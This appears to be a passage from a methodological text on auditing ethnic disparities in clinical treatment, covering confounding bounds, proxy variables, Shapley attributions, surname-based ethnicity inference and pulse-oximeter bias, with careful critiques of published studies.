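When a treatment is new, researchers can use older records to learn what happens to patients who don't get it. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use such records to compare how often doctors give the new treatment to patients in each ethnic group who would die without it. They calculate the highest and lowest treatment rates consistent with the data, without trying to identify those patients individually.

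Suppose older records indicate that 90 of 100 patients with certain features would die untreated, and doctors now treat 50 of the 100. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived without treatment, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 who would have died were treated. The treatment rate among those 90 is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever information the doctors used to choose. If the range for another ethnic group were 60% to 70%, no clinical sign missing from the record could explain the difference.

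The calculation assumes that patients with the same recorded features would face the same risk without treatment before and after the drug arrives. It also assumes that, within each ethnic group, the patients who would die untreated have the same mix of recorded features in both periods. Both assumptions are hard to meet for a disease like Covid-19, because new variants and vaccination kept changing who was at risk.

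Byun and colleagues studied the use of the Covid drug Paxlovid among eligible outpatients in a US database with over 7 million confirmed cases. When the analysis set no limit on the effect of hidden factors, its ranges for the treatment rate among patients who would die untreated were too wide to be useful, because few patients were in that group. If only one patient in 100 would die untreated and doctors treat 10, that patient may or may not be among the 10, so the group's treatment rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

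To get narrower ranges, the researchers limited how closely doctors' choices could track hidden risk. For patients with the same recorded features, this limit, γ, is the largest factor by which the chance of treatment may differ between those who would die untreated and those who would survive. When γ is 1, doctors' choices reflect no hidden information about who would die. Black patients had lower treatment rates than White patients if γ was at most 1.11, and lower rates than Asian patients if γ was at most 1.21.

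Byun and colleagues estimated that having diabetes changed a patient's chance of getting Paxlovid by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that the disparities are real unless some hidden factor is more influential than diabetes. This is correct given their assumptions, but a hidden factor could easily have an effect larger than 1.09. For example, the bedside sign described earlier raises the treatment rate from 50% to 90%. If 60% of the patients who would die and 30% of those who would survive have the sign, doctors treat 74% of the first group and 62% of the second. The ratio between these rates is 1.19, which is enough to put the comparison between Black and White patients in doubt.

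Even a secure finding of this kind wouldn't show that doctors responded to ethnicity, because the difference could also come from which patients get tested early and reach someone who can prescribe the drug. The method also can't be used for long-established treatments such as vasopressors, unless researchers can find a comparable place or period without them.

### Missing information and apparently odd decisions

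Benac and colleagues' version of inverse reinforcement learning matched more ICU decisions by allowing for missing information. It first finds a single reward that explains as many decisions as possible from the recorded data. It then fixes that reward and gives each patient's stay its own adjustments, with a penalty that keeps them small. The average size of the adjustments indicates how much unrecorded information it would take to make the remaining decisions look sensible.

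Benac and colleagues tested this measure by hiding information. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as they removed more of the patient's state. In the real ICU data on low blood pressure, it was 13.66 when the model was given only the time. Adding features that predicted treatment poorly hardly changed the average, but using all the recorded features reduced it to 5.63. The measure therefore depends on both the amount of recorded information and how useful it is.

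The adjustments also indicate where the record explains decisions poorly, which could help a hospital decide what else to record. They can't show what information was missing, or whether it was clinical at all, because the method assumes that clinicians choose nearly the best treatment given what they know. If doctors withheld vasopressors from Black patients out of prejudice, and the recorded state didn't include ethnicity, the method could account for their decisions with the same kind of adjustments it would use for an unrecorded bedside sign.

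## Variables that stand in for ethnicity

The Florida analysis was misleading because it left out a variable. A learned policy can also mislead because of what its inputs contain. Diagnoses, words in nursing notes and even heart rates differ on average between ethnic groups, so each carries some information about ethnicity, which makes it a proxy for ethnicity. A model can use these proxies to imitate clinicians who discriminate, even if it isn't given the patient's ethnicity. If it is given ethnicity, it can use that as a proxy for a clinical fact missing from its inputs.

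### Deleting the ethnicity field, and keeping it

Suppose two ethnic groups, W and B, are of equal size, and a variable P, perhaps a diagnosis, is present in 80% of group B and 20% of group W. Clinicians treat 70% of group W and 50% of group B, whatever the value of P. A researcher who wants a fair model removes ethnicity and fits a behaviour clone to P alone. Four in five patients with P belong to group B, so the clone learns to treat patients with P at a rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%. For patients without P, the rate is 66%.

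A reader of this clone will conclude that P lowers the chance of treatment by 12 points, although the clinicians ignored P. The clone also reproduces 7.2 points of the original 20-point gap between the groups, with an average treatment probability of 56.4% in group B and 63.6% in group W. It shifts some of the harm to patients in group W who have P, whose chance of treatment drops from 70% to 54%, while the chance for patients in group B without P rises from 50% to 66%.

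More proxies bring the clone closer to the original discrimination. With two variables like P, independent of each other within each group, it would reproduce 10.6 points, and with three, 13.2. If the inputs have no influence of their own on clinicians and the clone fits perfectly, then

reproduced gap = true gap × share of the variation in ethnicity that the inputs explain.

For P alone that share is 36%. A hospital record has hundreds of variables, so the share could be much higher.

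Now suppose the clinicians are fair and respond only to P, treating 50% of patients who have P and 70% of those who don't. They then treat 54% of group B and 66% of group W. In a clone that has ethnicity but not P as an input, the whole 12-point difference appears as an effect of ethnicity.

A clone that receives both variables gets both cases right, provided there are enough patients in all four combinations. Keeping the ethnicity field is therefore better than deleting it for studying the clinicians. But keeping the field separates ethnicity only from proxies that are also in the data.

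These two errors are hard to tell apart from the outside, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026). Their example is a hiring algorithm at Amazon that reportedly penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A model could learn this penalty from prejudiced hiring decisions, which is what most people blamed, but it could also learn it from fair decisions if its inputs left out something relevant to the job that differed between men and women.

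Isley and colleagues seem to have found a real case of this in 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They trained a model on a numerical summary of each application's text to predict admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20. Changing the names, pronouns and other signs of gender from female to male lowered the predicted score by 0.64 points, give or take 0.56. Yet the officers' scores showed no significant gender difference once adjusted for 396 features that staff considered relevant. The model was apparently biased against men although the officers were not. Some of the 396 features came from letters of recommendation, which may themselves be biased, so the officers' fairness is less certain than the model's bias.

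### Race in redacted notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested how well models could predict patients' race from nursing notes with the obvious words removed. They used notes on about 28,000 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC and about 30,000 from Columbia University's hospital in New York, all recorded as Black or White. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", and in the New York notes also the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals. The best model trained on the remaining text had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York; guessing would score 0.5.

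Some of the words the model relied on were clinical, such as "sickle" and "asthma", which pointed to Black patients. Others reflected religion or family life, such as "baptist", "kosher" and "husband". The most worrying were "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", which pointed to White patients, although nurses ought to look for these signs on everyone's skin. Adam and colleagues suggest that nurses may be missing them on darker skin, but say that their analysis can't establish this. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race reduced the AUC in Boston only to 0.73, so a longer list of forbidden words wouldn't solve the problem.

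The researchers also showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers conclude that models can detect race where human experts can't. The comparison supports this less strongly than it appears to, because a model would have scored only about 50% on the same notes. It had classified four correctly, got four wrong and been unsure about two. The best models also read all of a patient's notes together, while the physicians judged one note at a time. The study does show that physicians find it hard to identify race from these notes, and a reviewer checking a policy's inputs might well not notice that "husband" carries information about race.

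Adam and colleagues simulated a biased hospital to find out whether a treatment model would use this information. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly labelled half of these patients as having a condition that called for treatment. They then assigned treatment unequally, for instance to 80% of the eligible White patients and 70% of the eligible Black patients. A model trained on the redacted notes and the condition recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-point bias in the training data led to a 3-point gap in its recommendations, and a 30-point bias led to a gap of nearly 10 points.

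The formula for the reproduced gap gives a similar answer. If a model's scores follow a bell curve within each group, an AUC of 0.83 means the model explains roughly a third of the variation in race, so a clone should reproduce roughly a third of the bias. The simulation can't show how biased real treatment was, because the researchers invented the treatment decisions.

Later work has found the same problem in other kinds of text. When Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the applications, a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.81. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) studies software that hides race in police reports before prosecutors read them. It warns that even redaction that meets California's legal requirements may leave enough clues for a prosecutor to guess a person's race. It uses language models to look for those clues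 because repeatedly testing the software on prosecutors would be expensive.

Many newer policies take as input the lists of numbers that a language model produces from a note, rather than the note's words. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses notes from MIMIC-IV to identify features inside two versions of the language model Gemma 2 that predict a patient's race. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) sets up a test of how much such numbers reveal about race, with 239,467 hospital discharge notes. A researcher can't spot a stand-in for ethnicity by looking through these lists, because the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

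### Race in vital signs and images

Leaving out free text doesn't remove information about ethnicity either. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tried to predict recorded ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation during the first day of intensive care. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients of the same sex and admission diagnosis and of similar age and severity of illness. Their best model had an AUC of 0.74.

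Readings from pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and are less accurate on darker skin, contributed the most. But when the researchers used only measurements taken from inside the body, the AUC was still 0.64. How often staff took measurements was much less informative, with an AUC of 0.57. Velichkovska and colleagues couldn't determine where the remaining information came from. They suggest that the severity score may be less accurate for some groups, in which case the matched patients weren't equally ill. They also didn't match patients by hospital, so differences in equipment or practice between the 208 hospitals may have helped the model.

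Medical images contain a lot of information about race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to recognise race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible, and got AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diseases gave at most 0.61, so these obvious explanations didn't account for the models' performance. The models did better than chance even after the researchers shrank the images to four pixels by four.

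More recent studies suggest that much of the racial signal in medical images comes from how hospitals make them. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from X-rays largely to non-biological confounders. In heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that models predicted race mostly from areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image.

A model that could predict race doesn't necessarily do so when it is trained for another task. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a neural network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, froze it, and then trained a small add-on to predict race from the network's internal features. The add-on reached an AUC of only 0.64. They cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks encoded race about as much as a network trained on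 everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had taught them little or nothing about race.

That is reassuring for diagnosis, but probably less so for behaviour cloning. Training pushes a network to extract race only if race helps to predict the label. Race may not help to predict a disease, but it does help to predict treatment if clinicians treat Black and White patients differently. A clone is then likely to learn to infer race from whatever inputs are available.

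A researcher might therefore want to remove proxies as well as the ethnicity field. In an experiment by Sutariya and Petersen, cropping X-rays to the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 on images from another hospital, with hardly any loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference on images from the original hospital. Proxies are harder to remove from treatment records without losing clinical information, because sickle cell disease, blood pressure and heart rate all help predict ethnicity. Isley and colleagues note that a model whose inputs contain no information about group membership must select people from every group at the same rate. If one ethnic group arrives sicker than another, such a policy will undertreat it.

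### What feature importances measure

Researchers often try to explain a learned policy by ranking its inputs. Such a ranking measures how useful each input is for predicting decisions, so a high rank for ethnicity doesn't show that it mattered to the clinicians. The developers of the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment, ranked inputs this way for doctors and for their system. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes the rankings as an indicator of which parameters were important to each. But in the example with the discriminating clinicians, P would be at the top of the ranking for a clone without ethnicity, even though P wasn't important to anyone.

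Many rankings use Shapley values, which come from a 1953 formula for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction for one patient, the method starts from the average prediction and reveals the patient's inputs one at a time. Each input's credit is the change in the prediction when that input is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The credits add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

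Computing a Shapley value requires an assumption about the inputs not yet revealed. A conditional Shapley value averages over patients who share the inputs revealed so far, so revealing one input also gives information about the others. An interventional Shapley value fills in the missing inputs from randomly chosen patients, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two generally agree only when the inputs are independent.

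*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ, using a model that receives two identical inputs and uses only one. For a medical version, suppose that everyone in group B speaks a certain language at home and nobody in group W does. Clinicians treat 70% of W and 50% of B. One clone uses the ethnicity field and ignores language, another uses language and ignores ethnicity, and both make the same prediction for every patient. For someone in group B, the prediction is 50% and the average is 60%, so there are −10 points to divide between ethnicity and language.

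| | Credit to ethnicity | Credit to language |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, clone uses ethnicity | −5 | −5 |
| Conditional, clone uses language | −5 | −5 |
| Interventional, clone uses ethnicity | −10 | 0 |
| Interventional, clone uses language | 0 | −10 |

Conditional values split the credit equally because either input can be inferred from the other. Interventional values credit whichever input the clone learned to use in training, which may depend on the order of the columns. Ethnicity can therefore rank first in one model and last in another that is equally accurate. Neither row of the table shows whether the clinicians responded to ethnicity or to language, and no other analysis of these records could, because the two always vary together.

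Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version because it gives no credit to an input that the model does not use. They state that it describes only how inputs affect the model's outputs, not how the features are related in the world. That makes it the better choice for a claim about the model. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that this version tests the model on combinations of inputs absent from its training data, such as a member of group W who speaks group B's language. The conditional version avoids this but needs another model of how the inputs are related.

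Conditional values can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Some researchers see this as an advantage because it might expose a policy that relies on ethnicity through proxies. The example of the invented clinicians shows why that is risky. Suppose a clone receives only P and makes a prediction for a patient in group B who has P. If the clinicians discriminate and ignore P, the prediction is 6 points below average, and ethnicity's conditional value is −1.8 points. If the clinicians are fair and respond only to P, the prediction is 10 points below average, and ethnicity's conditional value is −3 points. Ethnicity gets 30% of the credit in both cases, and its value is larger in points when the clinicians ignored ethnicity.

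Shapley rankings can become unstable even when a proxy is an imperfect copy of ethnicity, as real proxies usually are. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) examines how these rankings differ between equally valid models when inputs are correlated. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), rankings can even differ between runs of popular Shapley software on the same model and prediction, because the software estimates the values from random samples.

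A more careful approach is to look at many good models at once. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures a model's reliance on an input by scrambling that input and dividing the new prediction error by the old one. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. The paper finds the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict almost as well as the best. It applies this method to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and concludes that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors.

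For a treatment policy, a range from 1 to 1.5 for ethnicity would mean that some accurate models use ethnicity and others don't. A single ranking would hide that difference. But a lower limit of 1 wouldn't rule out that ethnicity influenced the clinicians' decisions, because a model that doesn't use ethnicity may use proxies for it. Nor would a lower limit above 1 prove that it did, since ethnicity may be standing in for a clinical fact that isn't in the data.

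### Two policies for the same cancer patient

*DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024), a tool for planning the treatment of head and neck cancer, shows how much the kind of policy matters. It has two policies, trained on the records of 526 patients at one Texas cancer centre. The imitation policy predicts what the physicians would do, and the "optimal" policy looks for the treatment with the best predicted outcomes. The tool explains each recommendation by comparing the patient with a default patient, who has the most common value for characteristics such as race and the lowest value for most measures of severity. Its method, integrated gradients, gradually changes the default patient's values into the real patient's and adds up how much each input changes the recommendation along the way. Integrated gradients differs from Shapley values that average over other patients, but its credits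 also add up to the total difference between the two patients' recommendations.

In a case study, a clinician and a data researcher looked at an African American patient with a large tumour. The imitation policy recommended chemotherapy alongside radiation, and the tool attributed 33 percentage points of that recommendation's probability to the patient's race. When they changed only the race entry to White, the policy gave a 73% probability of no chemotherapy. The optimal policy recommended no chemotherapy, with race contributing less than 1%.

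Wentzel and colleagues write that the group "confirmed that, indeed, race has an impact on physician treatment". But changing the race entry confirms only that race affects the imitation policy. About 85% of the centre's patients were White, so the policy learned from perhaps 80 patients from all other groups combined, and a few unusual cases could have strongly influenced it. Race may also have stood in for something missing from the inputs. In their other case study, the researchers suggest that a decision might have depended on a fact recorded only in notes, such as the patient having a single kidney.

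The optimal policy's small number for race isn't evidence that the physicians ignored race, because this policy wasn't imitating them. It also doesn't show that race is irrelevant to outcomes in general, because it comes from one patient. The number may also be small partly because, for the optimal policy only, the researchers randomly shuffled each pre-treatment feature a quarter of the time during training. Shuffling weakens the correlations between race and other features, which makes race much less useful to a model as a proxy.

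The contrast is still a useful warning about this patient's care. If the imitation policy had been adopted by the hospital, it would have recommended different treatment for a Black patient and a White patient with otherwise identical entries, whatever the reason for the difference in the training data.

### Ethnicity as recorded and as inferred

The ethnicity field is itself a proxy when the question is about perceived ethnicity, and it is inconsistent. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) describes an attempt to combine records from 56 US health care institutions, which used ten classification schemes between them. Many entries fitted none of the standard categories, and ethnicity was often missing, particularly for Hispanic patients.

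Random errors in recorded ethnicity usually make a gap between two groups look smaller. For example, a 20-point gap shrank to 15 when doctors took a quarter of the patients recorded as Black to be White. Errors related to illness can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients arrive, half of each group severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of severe and 20% of mild cases regardless of ethnicity. Registration staff can't question patients who are barely conscious, and they record half of the severely ill Black patients as White. The recorded treatment rates are then 40% for Black patients and 56% for White patients, although the true rate is 50% in both groups. Adjusting for severity would remove this false gap, but only if severity is in the data.

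When records contain no ethnicity at all, researchers often infer it from surname and address. The standard method in the US, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two facts from the census: how common a surname is in each group, and how large each group is in the person's neighbourhood. For each group it calculates

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | group) × P(group | place),

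and scales the results to add up to one. Suppose a neighbourhood is 20% Black and 80% White, and a surname belongs to 0.6% of Black people and 0.2% of White people. The products are 0.12 and 0.16, so a resident with this name has a 43% probability of being Black.

Many studies then assign each person to the most likely group, which would make this resident White. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove that this makes disparities look too small, even if the probabilities are exactly right. Within one neighbourhood, and assuming that treatment doesn't depend on a person's name once ethnicity is known,

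estimated gap = true gap × (1 − share of "White" people who are Black − share of "Black" people who are White),

where the quotation marks indicate the assigned group. If 10% of the people assigned to White are Black and 30% of those assigned to Black are White, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12.

Keeping each person's probabilities of belonging to each group works better than assigning the person to one group. Among Florida voters, who report their own race, assigning each person to one group overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

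BISG needs a table of surnames by race. The US Census Bureau's table covers only surnames that at least 100 people have, and only broad groups. Chasalow and colleagues replace the table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone would be misleading. For example, "Lee" is on their list of Asian surnames, but most people called Lee in Florida are White or Black. The method therefore uses the lists only to sort names into clusters of similar names, and uses geography to infer which groups have those names.

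Suppose names in one cluster belong to 6% of people in a district that is 10% Asian, and to 22% of people in a district that is 50% Asian. If a is the share of Asian people with these names and o is the share of everyone else with them, then 0.1a + 0.9o = 0.06 and 0.5a + 0.5o = 0.22, so a = 42% and o = 2%. Someone with one of these names therefore has a 70% probability of being Asian in the first district and a 95% probability in the second.

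In tests on US voter files, the method was about as accurate as BISG. It also did well at distinguishing Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 US census, and at distinguishing religious groups in Lebanon. Hospitals could use it to study groups that a single "Asian" category combines. But like BISG, it assumes that people of the same ethnicity have the same mix of names wherever they live. This may be false if recent immigrants settle in particular districts.

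Chasalow and colleagues estimate disparities from the probabilities with a method that assumes, as the formula above does, that treatment doesn't depend on the name once ethnicity and place are known. This assumption is a problem in a study of doctors' decisions, because doctors perceive ethnicity partly from the name on a chart. If they treat a Hispanic patient called Martínez differently from a Hispanic patient called Martin, the assumption fails because of the discrimination that the researchers want to measure.

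## Clinical variables that ethnicity itself affects

A diagnosis or a word in a nurse's note can help predict a patient's ethnicity even if ethnicity didn't cause it. Other clinical variables differ between ethnic groups because ethnicity, or an associated trait such as skin colour, affects them or how accurately staff can measure them. Jeong and colleagues ask whether ethnicity or clinical features changed a treatment, but with these variables the answer can be both, because ethnicity may have changed the treatment by changing the clinical features. The clearest example is blood oxygen.

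### An oxygen reading that depends on skin colour

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or ear lobe to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment interferes with the measurement, so readings tend to be too high in people with darker skin. Testing blood from an artery gives an accurate figure, but it requires a needle in the wrist and is hard to repeat often. Patients have hidden hypoxaemia if their oximeter reading looks acceptable but their arterial saturation is dangerously low (below 88%).

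*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial tests in 87,971 hospital visits. Hidden hypoxaemia, which is low arterial oxygen that the oximeter misses, occurred in 6.8% of Black, 6.0% of Hispanic, 4.9% of White and 4.8% of Asian patients. A Black patient with an oximeter reading of 97% was about as likely to have hidden hypoxaemia as a White patient with a reading of 94%. These figures cover only patients who had an arterial test. Staff did one in 5.6% of White patients' visits but only 2.8% of Black patients' visits, although the groups had similar scores for heart and lung failure. If staff tested Black patients only when they looked especially ill, the figures could overstate the difference between the groups.

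An invented example shows how this affects a learned policy. A hospital has 200 White and 200 Black patients, and 100 in each group have low oxygen. The oximeter gives a low reading for 90 of these White patients, 75 of these Black patients, and nobody else. Doctors give oxygen to exactly the patients with low readings.

Perceived ethnicity has no direct effect on these doctors' decisions. A behaviour clone that receives the reading will predict those decisions perfectly, and its adjusted gap will be zero. Yet 90% of the White patients who need oxygen get it, compared with 75% of the Black patients. If the clone receives arterial saturation instead of the reading, it will show this 15-point gap, and a researcher might wrongly blame the doctors for considering ethnicity.

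The opposite mistake is also possible. A doctor who knows about the fault might start oxygen at a slightly higher reading in Black patients. This doctor responds to perceived ethnicity, and comparing patients with the same reading would seem to show favouritism towards Black patients. But patients with equal need may get more similar treatment from this doctor than from colleagues who follow the reading exactly.

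The fault also affects claims about the model. If a policy relies on the reading, changing the patient's recorded ethnicity may not change the policy's output, even though the policy will undertreat Black patients. Velichkovska and colleagues found that the readings also help a model infer ethnicity.

### Oxygen treatment in Boston

*Assessment of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Oxygen Supplementation Among Patients* (Gottlieb, Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern in the MIMIC-IV records of 3,069 patients who spent at least 12 hours in intensive care before needing any advanced breathing support. Of these, 2,667 were White, 207 Black, 112 Hispanic and 83 Asian. The study averaged each patient's oxygen saturation and the flow of oxygen through a nasal tube over up to five days.

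At the same arterial saturation, oximeter readings were 0.9 percentage points higher in Black patients than in White patients, and 0.6 points higher in Asian and Hispanic patients. Staff gave Black and Asian patients 0.29 litres of oxygen per minute less than White patients, and Hispanic patients 0.24 litres less. After adjustment for the discrepancy between oximeter readings and arterial saturation, ethnicity no longer had a statistically significant association with oxygen flow. The discrepancy accounted for an estimated reduction of 0.16 litres per minute (95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.25).

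This fits the invented hospital, where staff follow a faulty reading and don't respond to ethnicity. But the groups were small, so a non-significant result doesn't rule out some direct effect, and 0.16 litres is only a little over half of the original differences. Giving oxygen also raises saturation, so cause and effect are hard to separate in averages over the same days. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Racial Disparities in Care Tied to Differences in Pulse Oximeter Performance* (2022) lists as further limitations that the data came from one hospital, covered only oxygen given by nasal tube, and included patients' race but not their skin tone.

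Studies of Covid-19 suggest that the errors can also delay care. In *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer*, White and non-White patients had the same oximeter readings when staff moved them to intensive care, but the non-White patients had lower arterial saturation. Indian and Pakistani patients also took about 3 more breaths per minute than White patients, and Black and mixed-race patients about 4 more, which suggests their lungs were failing more severely by then. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* reports that staff were more likely to miss that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for Covid treatment.

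### Following one causal path

A path-specific effect is the part of an effect that runs along one causal route. Here the routes from ethnicity to treatment run through the doctor's perception, the patient's health and the oximeter. To isolate the route through oxygen measurements, researchers compare the treatment a patient would receive if Black with the treatment the patient would receive if still Black but with the oxygen measurements they would have had if White.

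*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* does this for invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. Let Y(b) be the decision if the patient were Black, and Y(b, O(w)) the decision in the imaginary case, where O stands for the oxygen measurements. Then

path-specific effect = E[Y(b)] − E[Y(b, O(w))].

Nobody observes the second average, but under certain assumptions researchers can calculate it as

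Σ P(c) · P(t | b, c) · P(o | w, t, c) · E[Y | b, o, t, c],

summing over all values of c, t and o. The calculation starts with the patients' characteristics before intensive care (c), such as age and chronic illness. It gives them the test results and vital signs (t) that Black patients with those characteristics have, then the oxygen measurements (o) that White patients with the same characteristics and test results have. Finally, it applies the policy that clinicians follow for Black patients, which a behaviour clone could supply.

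In the invented hospital, 37.5% of all Black patients get oxygen. If they had the readings that White patients would have had, 45% would get it. The path-specific effect is −7.5 percentage points, which is the whole effect of ethnicity because the doctors don't respond to ethnicity directly.

This calculation needs more assumptions than an adjusted gap does. It assumes that, after accounting for the recorded variables, no unrecorded factor affects both race and the later variables, or both the measurements and the decision to ventilate. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other test results. This last assumption is hard to believe in intensive care, where a pneumonia more severe than the record indicates would both lower a patient's oxygen and speed up their breathing. The researchers acknowledge that such a factor would make the effect impossible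 to calculate from the data.

The formula also assumes that, given the other variables, the oxygen measurements a patient would have if White are unrelated to how doctors would treat the same patient if Black. No experiment can check this, because it would have to observe the same patient as both. But a hospital could test the effect of replacing its oximeters with ones that work equally well on all skin tones. That trial would answer a more practical question and would not require imagining a patient with a different ethnicity.

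### Whether doctors ventilate, and for how long

The researchers compared Black and White patients using 37,222 stays from eICU, a database covering hospitals across the US, and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV. They included only stays of at least 24 hours with both an oximeter reading and a matching arterial test.

Their doubly robust estimator combines predictions of the decision with weights that make the groups comparable. Its error depends on the product of the errors in these two parts, so the estimate can be accurate if either part is. But a few patients with very large weights can make it unstable. The researchers therefore rescaled the weights to average one, which they call self-normalisation. They tested this on simulated patients modelled on MIMIC-IV, for whom the true effect was 0.001. The ordinary estimator gave 0.025 with a standard error of 0.176, while the self-normalised one gave 0.004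 with a standard error of 0.004.

In the real data, the path through oxygen measurements lowered Black patients' chance of ventilation by 0.21 percentage points in eICU and by 0.46 points in MIMIC-IV. It also lengthened their ventilation by 2.3 hours in eICU and by 7.4 hours in MIMIC-IV. The researchers conclude that bias from oximetry mainly affects how long ventilation lasts and has little effect on whether doctors start it. They suggest that doctors already have enough other information for that decision.

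The finding about starting ventilation is plausible, and it doesn't contradict the Boston study of oxygen flow. Nurses can adjust oxygen in direct response to a reading, whereas a doctor considering ventilation also looks at how hard the patient is breathing and how well they are responding to other treatment. However, the researchers criticise Gottlieb and colleagues for considering only one mediator. When the researchers left the other test results out of their own analysis, the estimated disparity sometimes grew and could change direction.

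The finding about duration is much harder to interpret. The oxygen measurements include each patient's true arterial saturation as well as the oximeter's error, so the path also includes the effect of any real difference in oxygen levels between the groups. The measurements are averages from before ventilation began, so they leave out the readings that help doctors decide when to stop. If oximeters overestimated oxygen at that point, doctors would probably stop too early, which would shorten ventilation. Delayed treatment could have made some patients sicker and so lengthened their ventilation, but the study doesn't test this explanation. The confidence interval for the 7.4-hour estimate, 6.9 to 7.9, also looks too narrow for a dataset with only about 400 Black patients.

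### A protective effect that may not be protection

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) splits the effect of ethnicity on deaths, not on treatment, into parts. It uses 1,035,890 intensive care admissions from 181 Australian hospitals (38,736 of Indigenous people) and 38,844 admissions from Boston (4,640 of African American people). Indigenous patients died slightly more often than other Australians, while African American patients died less often than White patients.

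The researchers divided each difference in death rate into three parts. The confounded part comes from age, sex and, in Australia only, the socioeconomic position of the patient's neighbourhood. The indirect part comes from chronic illness, diagnosis, severity and whether the admission was planned. The direct part is the difference that remains between patients who match on all of these. The table gives the minority group's death rate minus the majority group's, in percentage points.

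| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The raw differences in death rate have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger (by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston), which lowered their death rate, while worse health and more emergency admissions raised it. The arithmetic is the same as in the comparison of learned policies, with death in place of treatment. The direct part corresponds to the policy part of the gap, and the other two parts together correspond to the patient mix.

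Judging by the direct part, belonging to a minority seems to protect patients. Plečko and colleagues doubt that the cause is biological, because the two minority groups have very different ancestry and the effect appeared for medical admissions but not surgical ones. Poverty is also an unlikely explanation, since it should raise the death rate.

They suspect the cause is who gets admitted. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. If poor access to family doctors lets preventable illnesses get worse, more people with those illnesses will end up in intensive care, and many of them will be less ill than their recorded variables suggest. Their death rate will be lower than that of majority patients with the same recorded values.

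Some of the evidence supports this. The protective effect tended to be stronger in the combinations of age and admission type where Indigenous people had the greatest excess of admissions, with a correlation of 0.45. Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care, as we would expect if care outside hospital were poor. But the correlation is moderate and comes from only twelve combinations, and the researchers note that differences in how common the diseases are could also matter.

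The Boston result does not show that doctors gave Black patients better care, and few people would conclude that it does. If the direct part had been +1.0 instead of −1.0, many readers would probably have called it discrimination, although it would have been just as uninformative about what doctors did. Both the direct part of a difference in deaths and the policy part of a treatment gap are residuals, so they include everything the recorded variables don't explain. Deaths are even further removed from doctors' choices, because they also depend on how ill patients were and how well the treatment worked. The same caution applies to *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026), which extends this kind of decomposition to survival time.

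### Confounder or mediator

Plečko and colleagues treat socioeconomic position as a confounder because it may be associated with ethnicity without resulting from it. But discrimination against Indigenous Australians has plausibly made many of them poorer, which would make socioeconomic position a mediator. Reclassifying it would move some of the difference in deaths from the confounded part to the indirect part, even though the data stayed the same.

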